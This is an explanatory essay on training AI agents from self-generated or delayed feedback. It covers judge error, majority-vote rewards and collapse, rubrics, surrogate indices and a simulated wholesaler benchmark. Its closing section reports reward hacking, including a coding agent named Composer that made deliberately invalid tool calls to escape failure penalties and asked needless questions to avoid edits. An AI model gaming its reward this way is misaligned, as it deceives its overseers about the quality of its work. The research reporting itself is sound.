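In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Models have improved since. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash repaired most of the artificial errors without feedback. Those errors may have been unusually easy to notice because each was in an otherwise sound answer, whereas a model's own mistake is usually consistent with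 what it has learned. Researchers have also begun to train models on thousands of self-judgments at once, rather than having them revise individual answers as Huang and colleagues did. Such training can work even when many of the judgments are wrong.

### What an unreliable judge lets through

Suppose 30% of the agent's attempts succeed, and its judge passes 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures. About 34% of the accepted lessons (14 out of 41) are therefore failures. In general, if p is the success rate, s the share of successes that the judge passes and f the share of failures that it passes, the share of failures among the lessons is

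(1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f).

This share rises steeply as the task gets harder, even if the judge stays equally good:

| Success rate | Successes accepted per 1,000 attempts | Failures accepted per 1,000 attempts | Failures among the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 40 | 5% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 30% | 270 | 140 | 34% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 198 | 96% |

Below a success rate of about 18%, most of the lessons come from failed attempts. To keep failures at 34% of the lessons when only one attempt in ten succeeds, the judge could pass no more than about 5% of failures. At a success rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.5%. A real judge would probably get worse on harder tasks, because the gaps in knowledge that cause the failures also make them harder for it to notice.

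Training on accepted attempts can still help an agent that fails 70% of the time, even if 34% of those attempts are failures. The effect over several rounds depends on which failures the judge accepts. Suppose that after each round, the agent reproduces exactly the mix of attempts that the judge accepted, though real training is less exact. If the judge accepts 90% of successes and a random 20% of failures, each round multiplies the odds of success by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

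Now suppose the judge rejects every failure except the refund mistake, which it always accepts and which initially occurs in 14% of attempts. The first round gives the same result as before. In later rounds, the judge still accepts every refund mistake but only 90% of the correct attempts, so the mistake becomes more common.

| Rounds of training | Success rate if the judge errs at random | Success rate if it always accepts the refund mistake |
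|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 56% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 43% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 21% |

A second review helps only with random errors. If the agent accepts an attempt only after two independent reviews pass it, the share of failures in the first round falls from 34% to 10%, but it stays at 34% if the second review repeats the errors of the first.

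### Rewards from the majority answer

A system can label its own answers without explicitly judging them, by taking the most common answer as correct. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most attempts are wrong. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on test problems without giving them the answers. The model attempted each problem 64 times, and the most common final answer became the label. The researchers then trained the model on 32 of these attempts, with a reward of 1 for each that matched the label and 0 for the others.

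Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it lost 1.4 points on the one science test. Gains were smaller on harder problems. On a set with five levels of difficulty, a smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Its answers on the easiest level also became 73% shorter, so it may have gained partly by finishing within the length limit.

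At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the majority answer and correctly earned 0. However, when the majority answer is wrong, every attempt that earns a 1 is wrong too.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation of why models improve even when some of the majority-vote labels they train on are wrong. Each training step adds up the updates from many problems, and a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the measured change in the model's output on that problem. The updates from wrong labels largely cancelled out because they pointed in unrelated directions, while those from correct labels shared a direction. On five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same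 direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error.

They also corrupted true rewards deliberately. If each reward flips at random with probability ε, where ε is below one half, the expected update is

(1 − 2ε) × the update from true rewards.

When rewards are flipped at random with probability ε = 0.3, the update is 40% of its normal size but still points the right way. Wilson and colleagues then flipped rewards by a rule that applied to every problem: the longest correct answers lost their reward, and the shortest wrong answers gained one. They compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the true update, on a scale from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). With 20% of rewards wrong, random flips scored about 1 and the rule scored 0.29. With 31% wrong, the rule scored −0.13, so training would have made the model slightly worse.

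The two columns of the refund example differ in this way. A mistaken belief about refunds affects every refund the agent handles, so the resulting errors all go in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect majority votes to fail where a misconception is widespread.

They trained one model twice from the same starting point, once on votes and once on true answers. After 20 steps, its accuracy on single attempts at 500 mathematics problems had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of its most common answer over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes mainly taught the model to give, in a single attempt, the answer it already gave most often.

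### How a model learns to agree with itself

Those runs were short, and performance has collapsed in longer ones. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes on three collections of mathematics problems. On two, peak performance matched that of training on true answers. On the third, which had 17,398 problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

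The model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped at the same time. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution to the training task, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 problems, with a reward based on either majority votes or one of four measures of the model's confidence. Scores rose and later fell under nearly all settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How the model collapsed depended on the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability.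 When the reward was low average uncertainty per token, the model repeated itself.

Their theory explains the pattern as sharpening: training makes the answers the model already tends to give even more likely. In an idealised case, fully optimising one round of votes multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether that answer is right or wrong. Here β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer.

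The collapse didn't occur in runs of 600 steps with 128 or fewer problems, apparently because the model changed less overall. In one such run, nearly all the majority answers were wrong, yet the model still improved on two other tests, so some of the gain from self-generated rewards must come from something other than correct labels, such as better formatting. This makes the early gains in all these experiments harder to interpret.

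The model's earlier training matters too. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority votes helped only models with extra training in mathematics. A general model with three billion weights improved on science problems at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Another model that had failed to learn from votes succeeded after pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Rahman and colleagues also gave models true answers but replaced some with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models learned almost as well with up to 30% of the answers replaced as with none replaced. This fits Wilson and colleagues' account, since each wrong answer was specific to one problem.

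Several methods are meant to make the vote safer. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise learns by ruling out answers that are probably wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses votes on a rephrased version of each question, and reports that voting accuracy stayed stable where that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. Rephrasing helps if the model's mistake depends on the wording, but an agent that is wrong about the law will give the same wrong answer to both versions.

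Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping before the collapse, which requires a small set of problems with known answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain why some outside check is hard to avoid. More attempts reduce random variation in the vote, but if the model's most common answer is wrong, its own answers generally can't reveal the error.

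### Rubrics for work without one right answer

Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. If the agent writes ten letters explaining a refund to a customer, no two will be identical, and several may be good. A rubric turns such work into a reward by scoring each criterion separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a list of k criteria for each task, where criterion c₁ has weight w₁ and so on. In its simplest form, with weights that add up to 1, the reward is

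w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k.

For the letter, the criteria might be the correct amount (weight 0.5), a clear reason for using the old tax rate (0.3) and a polite tone (0.2). A polite letter with the right amount but no reason would score 0.7. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward is the special case with only one criterion.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes several uses of rubrics in reinforcement learning. One project, QuRL, derives a separate rubric for each open-ended question from web pages and uses it as the reward in GRPO. Another study used right-or-wrong rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open questions, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. Rubrics can also penalise a faulty step in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right. These results are stronger evidence for adding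 rubrics to right-or-wrong rewards than for replacing those rewards with rubrics.

A model can help write the rubric as well as apply it. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026), Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells training tools, said that mistakes are easier to see in hindsight. Several models can review a record of the agent's work, and the faults they agree on can become rubric questions that take little compute to apply to later attempts. At the invoicing firm, they might find that the agent often forgets to mention the original invoice number. But if none of them has the rule on refunds, the rubric will omit it, and the criterion "correct amount" will reward letters with the wrong amount.

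### Three ways to make the judge more reliable

A firm can use a separate judge model whose weights stay frozen while the agent trains. The judge's standards then stay fixed, whereas a model that votes on its own answers changes its standards as it trains. But the firm has to build and test this second model and run it on every attempt. Kongsilp used a judge of this kind to interpret user reactions, and a few misread reactions were enough to ruin some of his models.

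A frozen judge also gets out of date as the agent improves. The agent makes new kinds of mistakes that nobody tested the judge on, and it may learn to exploit the judge's fixed weaknesses. Wilson and colleagues found that majority labels from a frozen copy of the model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but provided much less of the useful update. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a compromise in which a slowly updated copy supplies the labels, though the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

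The judge can instead change along with the agent. In a test by He and colleagues, a model proposed solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and then judged them itself, using the same weights for both jobs throughout training. This removes the need for a second model, though each attempt requires an extra round of judging. The model learned much better this way than when it was rewarded for confidence. The accuracy of the rewards fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judging, but then recovered and settled above 50%.

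A version of the model already trained to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of Countdown puzzles to more than 80%, with either of two wordings of the judging instruction. The base model learned with only one of the wordings. Countdown is a favourable test because checking a solution takes simple arithmetic, which a few lines of ordinary code could do perfectly. The experiment doesn't show that an agent could check its own work on tax rules, where one false belief would affect both the work and the judging.

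Only outside evidence can supply a fact that the model lacks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an external tool check to majority voting, so a less common answer that the tool supports can beat a popular wrong one. For agents that use software, Brown recommends comparing the final state of the database with the expected one. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, models that learned from the true outcome kept their gains, while those that judged themselves lost most of theirs.

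At the invoicing firm, the judge could look up the original sale and compare its tax rate with the rate on the refund. The firm would have to connect the judge to its records, give it permission to read customers' data and wait for each query. The check would still fail if the original sale carried the wrong rate, or if the agent had written the record that the judge checks. The judge also has to identify which evidence is relevant. Without the rule that the date of the sale determines the tax on a refund, it can approve the wrong rate even when it has the date.

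## Late and noisy business results

Looking up the original sale can show that a refund used the wrong tax rate, but not whether the mistake cost the firm anything. Renewals, profits and lawsuits are closer to what the firm cares about, but they are among the hardest signals to use.

A renewal decision can come up to a year after the work and has many possible causes. It also happens only once, so nobody can find out what the same customer would have done if every refund had been right. The tax rules, the market and the agent have probably changed in the meantime, so a lost contract may count against a version of the agent that the firm has already replaced. Dwarkesh Patel gives building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election as further examples. Their results may take months or years, and none of these tasks can be replayed.

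### Results that never arrive

Selective feedback is feedback that a learner gets for only some of its choices. For example, a hiring manager sees how the people she hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose she hires 10 of 100 applicants and eight of them do well. She chose much better than chance if only 20% of the rejected applicants would have done well, but no better than chance if 80% would have. Her records would be the same in both cases, so she couldn't tell which was true even after ten more years of hiring by the same rule.

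To find out, she would have to hire some applicants she would normally reject, which is expensive. The invoicing firm could do something similar cheaply by having the accountant check the invoices its agent finds doubtful and a random 2% of the rest. If the accountant sees only the doubtful ones, the agent gets no corrections on the invoices it was wrongly sure about.

Sometimes the learner's own choice hides the evidence of its mistake. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, studied AI agents that buy stock for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. If the shop sells 9 kg of a product on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of its 16 opening hours, the records show 9 kg, although customers may have wanted 18. An agent that mistakes sales for demand will order 9 kg again, run out again and find its forecast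 confirmed. The correction is

estimated demand = amount sold × 16 / (16 − hours empty).

This assumes that customers arrive evenly through the day, and it gives no result if the shelf was empty the whole time.

### How many customers a small gain requires

Chance can hide an improvement even when every result arrives. In an A/B test of a new version of the agent, statisticians call each randomly chosen group of customers an arm. A common rule for its size is

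n = 16 × σ² / δ².

Here n is the number of customers in each arm, σ² is the variance of the result across customers, and δ is the effect the firm hopes to detect. The factor of 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For this, δ must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the arms. The square of that standard error is 2σ²/n, so n must be 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16, times σ²/δ².

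Suppose 5% of visitors to an online shop buy something, and a new version raises this to 5.25%. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), here 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the effect is 0.0025. To detect the increase, the shop needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025², or about 122,000 visitors in each arm. It would need a quarter as many if the effect were twice as large.

The invoicing firm is much worse off. If 90% of its customers renew, detecting a rise to 92% takes 3,600 customers in each arm. The firm has 400 customers in total, so it could reliably detect only a rise of about 8.5 percentage points or more, to at least 98.5%, and each customer provides just one result a year. It can't detect a two-point rise on its own, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

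Profits are often noisier, because a few large customers can dominate the total. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) shows that the required sample size grows with the square of the ratio of a result's standard deviation to its average. Detecting a 5% rise in profit per customer takes about 57,600 customers in each group if that ratio is 3, and about 640,000 if it is 10.

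Random assignment keeps events that affect both arms of a test, such as a recession, from biasing the comparison. But the test compares whole versions of the agent, so it doesn't show which of the agent's actions made the difference.

### Learning from changes in a prediction

Temporal-difference learning reduces the wait by using changes in a prediction of the final result. The trainer keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward still to come from each state s. If a renewal earns 1 and a lost contract 0, V(s) is the estimated chance of renewal. Whenever a customer moves from state s to a new state s′, the trainer updates the estimate:

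V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)].

In this formula, r is any reward received on the way, and α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the estimate is 90% for customers without complaints and 60% for customers with an open complaint. If the agent gets a refund wrong and the customer complains before any reward arrives, the bracket equals 0 + 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. The trainer can use this −0.3 to discourage the agent's recent actions within weeks instead of waiting a year. With α = 0.1, the update also lowers the estimate for customers without complaints from 0.90 to 0.87.

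The estimates ultimately depend on completed contracts, and information from those contracts spreads slowly to earlier states. If every estimate starts at zero, the first renewal raises the estimate for the last state before it to 0.1. The next customer who follows the same path raises the estimate for the state before that to only 0.01, and a third customer raises the one before that to 0.001. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct such estimates can grow exponentially with the delay. A trainer can avoid this by waiting for the actual results, but those are noisy because they also reflect everything else that happened along the way.

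### Moving a late reward to earlier steps

RUDDER (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards") redistributes a late reward over the steps that led to it. A neural network reads completed episodes from start to finish and learns to predict the final reward at every step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its own reward. A correction at the end makes up any difference between the last prediction and the actual result. For one customer's year, the calculation might look like this:

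| Event | Predicted chance of renewal | Reward assigned |
|---|---|---|
| The year begins | 90% | +0.90 |
| The agent gets a refund wrong | 60% | −0.30 |
| The agent corrects it quickly | 80% | +0.20 |
| The firm raises its prices | 65% | −0.15 |
| The customer renews | | +0.35 |

The rewards add up to 1, the same as the original reward for the renewal. Because each episode's total reward stays the same, the redistribution doesn't change which behaviour is best. But the wrong refund now gets a negative reward even though the customer stayed, and the agent isn't blamed for the price rise.

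The network can assign credit to the wrong step if later records summarise earlier events. For example, if the customer's file says "angry about refund", the network could predict the lost contract from that entry alone and assign none of the blame to the refund itself. RUDDER therefore gives the network information about what changed at each step.

In one test, the agent had to accept a loss of 50 points at the second step to gain 150 at the twentieth, while any other choice earned 50 points immediately. RUDDER learned this much faster than temporal-difference methods. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also added RUDDER to a standard reinforcement-learning method and tested it on 52 Atari video games. The combination learned faster on 32 games and reached higher final scores on 29, with considerable gains on four games selected for their delayed rewards. They warn that RUDDER has trouble with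 very long episodes and can create misleading rewards.

Later methods divide the reward in different ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads it evenly over all the steps. This removes the delay, but within a single episode a mistake still gets the same reward as any other step.

RUDDER has less data to learn from in a business than in a video game. The network needs many completed episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained on 200 million frames of each game, whereas the firm has a few hundred renewals a year. The records may also omit the real cause of a loss, as with the tax-server outages. If the agent offers discounts mainly to customers who have threatened over the phone to leave, and nobody logs the calls, the network will wrongly attribute the losses to the discounts.

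### Combining early measures into a surrogate index

A surrogate is an early proxy for a late result, such as tumour size for survival in a cancer trial. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction of the late result. The invoicing firm could apply their method in three steps:

1. Give the new version of the agent to a random half of its customers, and record early measures such as complaints and corrected invoices over the first few months.
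2. Use older records, in which the firm already knows who renewed, to estimate how these measures predict renewal.
3. Apply that formula to every customer in the experiment, and compare the average predictions for the two halves.

The formula from step 2 is the surrogate index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. It gives the average late result Y for customers with early measures s and starting characteristics x, such as size and industry. In the simplest case, each measure has a fixed weight. Suppose each corrected invoice is associated with a renewal rate 4 percentage points lower, and each complaint with a rate 10 points lower. If the new version reduces corrected invoices by 0.5 and complaints by 0.1 per customer, the predicted increase in the renewal rate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 points.

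This prediction equals the true effect only under strong assumptions. The main one, called surrogacy, is that the agent affects renewal only in ways that the early measures capture. Once the firm knows a customer's early measures and starting characteristics, learning which version served that customer must add nothing to the prediction. The relation between early and late results must also be the same in the old records as in the experiment. (The third assumption, that the two halves are comparable, holds because the firm assigned customers at random.)

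Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-assistance programme with nine years of follow-up data. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and estimated the formula from 13,725 people at three other sites. The programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years, and an index built from the first 18 months of data predicted 6.1 points. The average effect over those 18 months was 11.7 points, which overstated the nine-year effect because the benefit later faded.

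The index didn't work with too little early data, and after one quarter it predicted a gain of only 1.1 points. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough for this programme, so Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. The firm would likewise have to wait for some renewals before it could trust its formula.

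### When the early measure has the wrong sign

A surrogate can work well for years and then fail on a new kind of change. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online shop that runs informative advertisements and learns that clicks predict purchases. If the shop then tries clickbait, clicks rise but interest in the product doesn't. Adding time spent on the site to the index would reduce the error.

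*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case at Facebook. For a random group of users, the company ranked posts without some of its quality rules, including rules against clickbait. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A system trained on the one-month result would have learned to show people more of the posts that eventually made them less active.

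Hidden common causes can produce the same error. People with a lot of free time use a service more this month and next year, so old records exaggerate how much early use causes later use. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), an index built from such records can overestimate long-term effects, and a change may raise early use while reducing long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the method for cases with hidden common causes.

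Sigerson and colleagues report the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that a change's short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions tended to involve content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to raise revenue in games. The researchers also found that the short-term version of the desired result is often hard to improve on as a surrogate for the long-term one. However, systematic public evidence is scarce, and companies usually stop experiments that start badly. This is another case of selective feedback, because companies rarely learn when a change that looked harmful at first would have helped later.

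*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with actual two-month results in experiments at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the tests had no significant effect at two months. Of the changes that the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79% had a significant benefit at two months. The index would have missed 35% of the changes that had such a benefit. Two months is also short compared with the two years of the Facebook case.

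Optimizing for the index can still work better than optimizing for early revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used the index to choose which customers to target and checked the choices against 18 months of revenue. Choosing customers to maximize revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

### AI agents running a simulated wholesaler

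SMB Bench, a simulated wholesaler built by Bansal and colleagues, tests whether agents can deal with delayed consequences themselves. An agent buys 18 to 20 perishable products over 90 days for walk-in shoppers and six regular customers, such as restaurants. Each morning it starts a new conversation with its own notes and access to the firm's records. It can order stock and decide whether the firm should cover shortages in regular customers' deliveries by buying at emergency prices, about 2.5 times wholesale. The simulator calculates the profit once, after the last day.

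Each of the six businesses has three versions that look identical on the first day. In the normal version, missed deliveries don't affect later orders. In the second, they make regular customers order less in the following weeks, and three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short reduce those customers' order volume by two thirds. The third adds a supplier that becomes unreliable on day 21.

Of 16 recent models, only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule that takes no notes and never changes:

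| Buyer | Average profit per 90 days |
|---|---|
| Planner that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Script written from expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest score) | −$8,667 |

The models often recognised a problem without acting on it. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs by nine models in which missed deliveries drove customers away. In 21% of the runs, the agent wrote that its own missed deliveries had caused the fall in orders, but in just 4% of the runs it also protected all six customers within three days of writing this. In 107 of the 136 cases where agents wrote down a demand forecast, they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount.

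One run by Gemini 4 Argon did much better. It protected two customers on day 2. On day 10 it compared them with the four unprotected customers, whose orders had roughly halved, and it protected those four the same morning. This was in effect a small experiment with a comparison group. Six customers were enough because the effect was huge, but a 2% effect would have been too small to detect.

### Training on the whole quarter

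Bansal and colleagues then tried to train an openly available model, Qwen3.8-27B, to run the wholesaler better. They used four businesses for training, a fifth for choosing the settings, and the last for a final test.

Early attempts rewarded the model for a single decision, how many onions to restock. Each morning's order earned a score based on its estimated profit compared with the order a fixed rule would have placed. The daily scores rose reliably, but profit over 90 days fell, and the gains didn't carry over to other businesses. The score didn't account for how one order affects the rest of the firm. Products share delivery trucks with minimum order sizes, leftover stock ages, and money spent on onions isn't available for emergency purchases. The model learned to order aggressively, and some early versions overfilled the warehouse, which had to refuse up to 306 cases of goods in a quarter.

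Training a model to copy good buyers also failed. The team fine-tuned an older Qwen model on 65,235 tool calls from 44 of the most profitable runs. In 24 tests, the model continued an existing run from day 60. It stopped early in 17 of them, mostly because of malformed tool calls, and never earned more than the run it continued. The public records left out the buyers' private reasoning, which may be why copying their actions helped so little.

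A method that graded whole continuations worked better. The simulator restored a morning between days 60 and 85 from an earlier run by a leading model, and Qwen played from there to the end four times. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if its profit for the whole quarter was higher than in the original run, and 0 if it was lower or the continuation crashed. All four continuations had the same past and later chance events as the original run, so differences in profit came from the decisions after that morning. Delivery fees, spoiled goods and lost customers counted towards the reward.

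Rewarding profit in dollars worked less well than the yes-or-no reward, because a crash counted as a loss of about $65,000. Even a poor attempt that reached the end looked excellent next to one that crashed, so training reinforced it. On the same starting mornings, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% at the same stage with the yes-or-no reward.

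After only four updates, with 16 continuations each, the trained model behaved more consistently in the final test. It withdrew protection from customers an average of once per quarter, down from 5.8 times, and lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, down from three. It still lost $4,495 per quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model. That $1,489 improvement had a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. Training also covered only the last 5 to 30 days of a quarter, which may be too short for many delayed effects to appear.

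Written instructions may have helped more than the changes to the weights. On the business used for choosing the settings, the untrained model lost $8,599 per quarter with basic instructions but earned $1,216 with a longer set. The longer set included the correction for empty shelves and a rule to protect every customer from the first day. Part of this gain came from fewer crashes, and the researchers refined the instructions on the same business. They also worked out the rules themselves from the training records, so the result doesn't show that an agent could find such rules alone.

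One of these rules seems to have caused a new problem. It limited the model's stock of each product to what the model expected to sell before the price had to come down. In the final test, the trained model had less than a day's stock on average, although deliveries took 1.3 days. It spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes had no cash left to protect its customers. Bansal and colleagues think the stock limit is a plausible cause, but they didn't rerun the quarters without it.

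## How learning systems game their feedback

When the wholesaler's model learned to order too many onions, its daily score rose while the firm's profit fell. This is reward hacking, and it doesn't require an intention to cheat. Training makes any behaviour that earns more reward more likely, even when the reward comes from a flaw in the measurement.

Suppose the invoicing firm trains its agent on predictions of how the accountant would rate each piece of work. At first, the attempts with the highest predicted ratings are better, because they have correct totals and clear explanations. Once most attempts have these qualities, prediction errors more often determine which attempt ranks highest. That attempt may then be the one with the most confident summary, even if the agent skipped a check.

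In the simplest case, the score is the true quality X plus independent random noise Z. If both follow a bell curve, the part of any gain in the score that is real is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the quality of the work and the noise in its score vary equally, half of a gain in score is real. This noise slows progress but never reverses it. Actual quality falls only if the score becomes misleading for the kind of work that training moves the system towards. For example, an accountant may prefer short explanations because long ones waste her time, but an agent trained too far towards brevity will leave out warnings she needs.

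### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" model with six billion weights in place of human judges. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

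They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other way was reinforcement learning. In both cases, they measured how far the model's behaviour had moved from its starting point by a quantity called the KL divergence, and defined d as its square root. The gain in the gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

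Here α reflects how fast the real result improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. In the second formula, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

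Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

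How much additional feedback helps is a more recent result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the real gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in the quality of possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given request. The limit is the smaller of the two terms. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation adds risk without raising the limit, so a firm with few comparisons should let them change its model only a little.

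The best gains in experiments by Aouad and colleagues grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 41% between a thousand comparisons and a million. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly. The researchers used no human judges, and they selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a model on the proxy. They also collected all the comparisons in advance, so a deployed system that keeps gathering reactions to its newest behaviour might do better.

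In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern in actual training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, with a cheap judge model scoring its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one costing 20 times as much graded the model on a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

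The stronger judge could also be wrong, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other judge's score rose. Yang and colleagues blame criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics and can be satisfied with a tidy layout, regardless of content. At each step, they randomly leave 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward so that no single trick always earns reward. On science questions, dropping about half the criteria reduced the later decline from 21.5 to 16.4 points but did not prevent it.

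### Composer's two exploits

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer, the coding agent that Cursor retrains every few hours on users' reactions, has exploited its reward. The first arose because Cursor's software originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

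Training can produce this behaviour without rewarding broken calls. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds at 20% of its hardest tasks. A genuine attempt at one of these tasks then earns −0.6 on average, while an attempt with a broken call is discarded and counts for nothing. Each update makes genuine attempts less likely and the agent's other options, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, so a genuine attempt, at −0.6, would be the better choice. Cursor hasn't said how it noticed the exploit. Feng encountered the same loophole in a simulated environment, where a model could escape a score of zero by running out of time.

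In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This exploit was harder to recognise because a good agent does ask when a request is ambiguous. The reward should have discouraged asking beyond some point, but a quirk in the formula meant that it never did. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula.

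Cursor Tab also gets a reward of 0 when it suggests nothing, but Cursor wants that outcome because the user didn't ask for a suggestion, whereas a user who gives Composer a task expects it to do some work. At the invoicing firm, one question about old refunds could prevent an expensive mistake, but an agent that asked before every change would leave most of the thinking to the accountant.

### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

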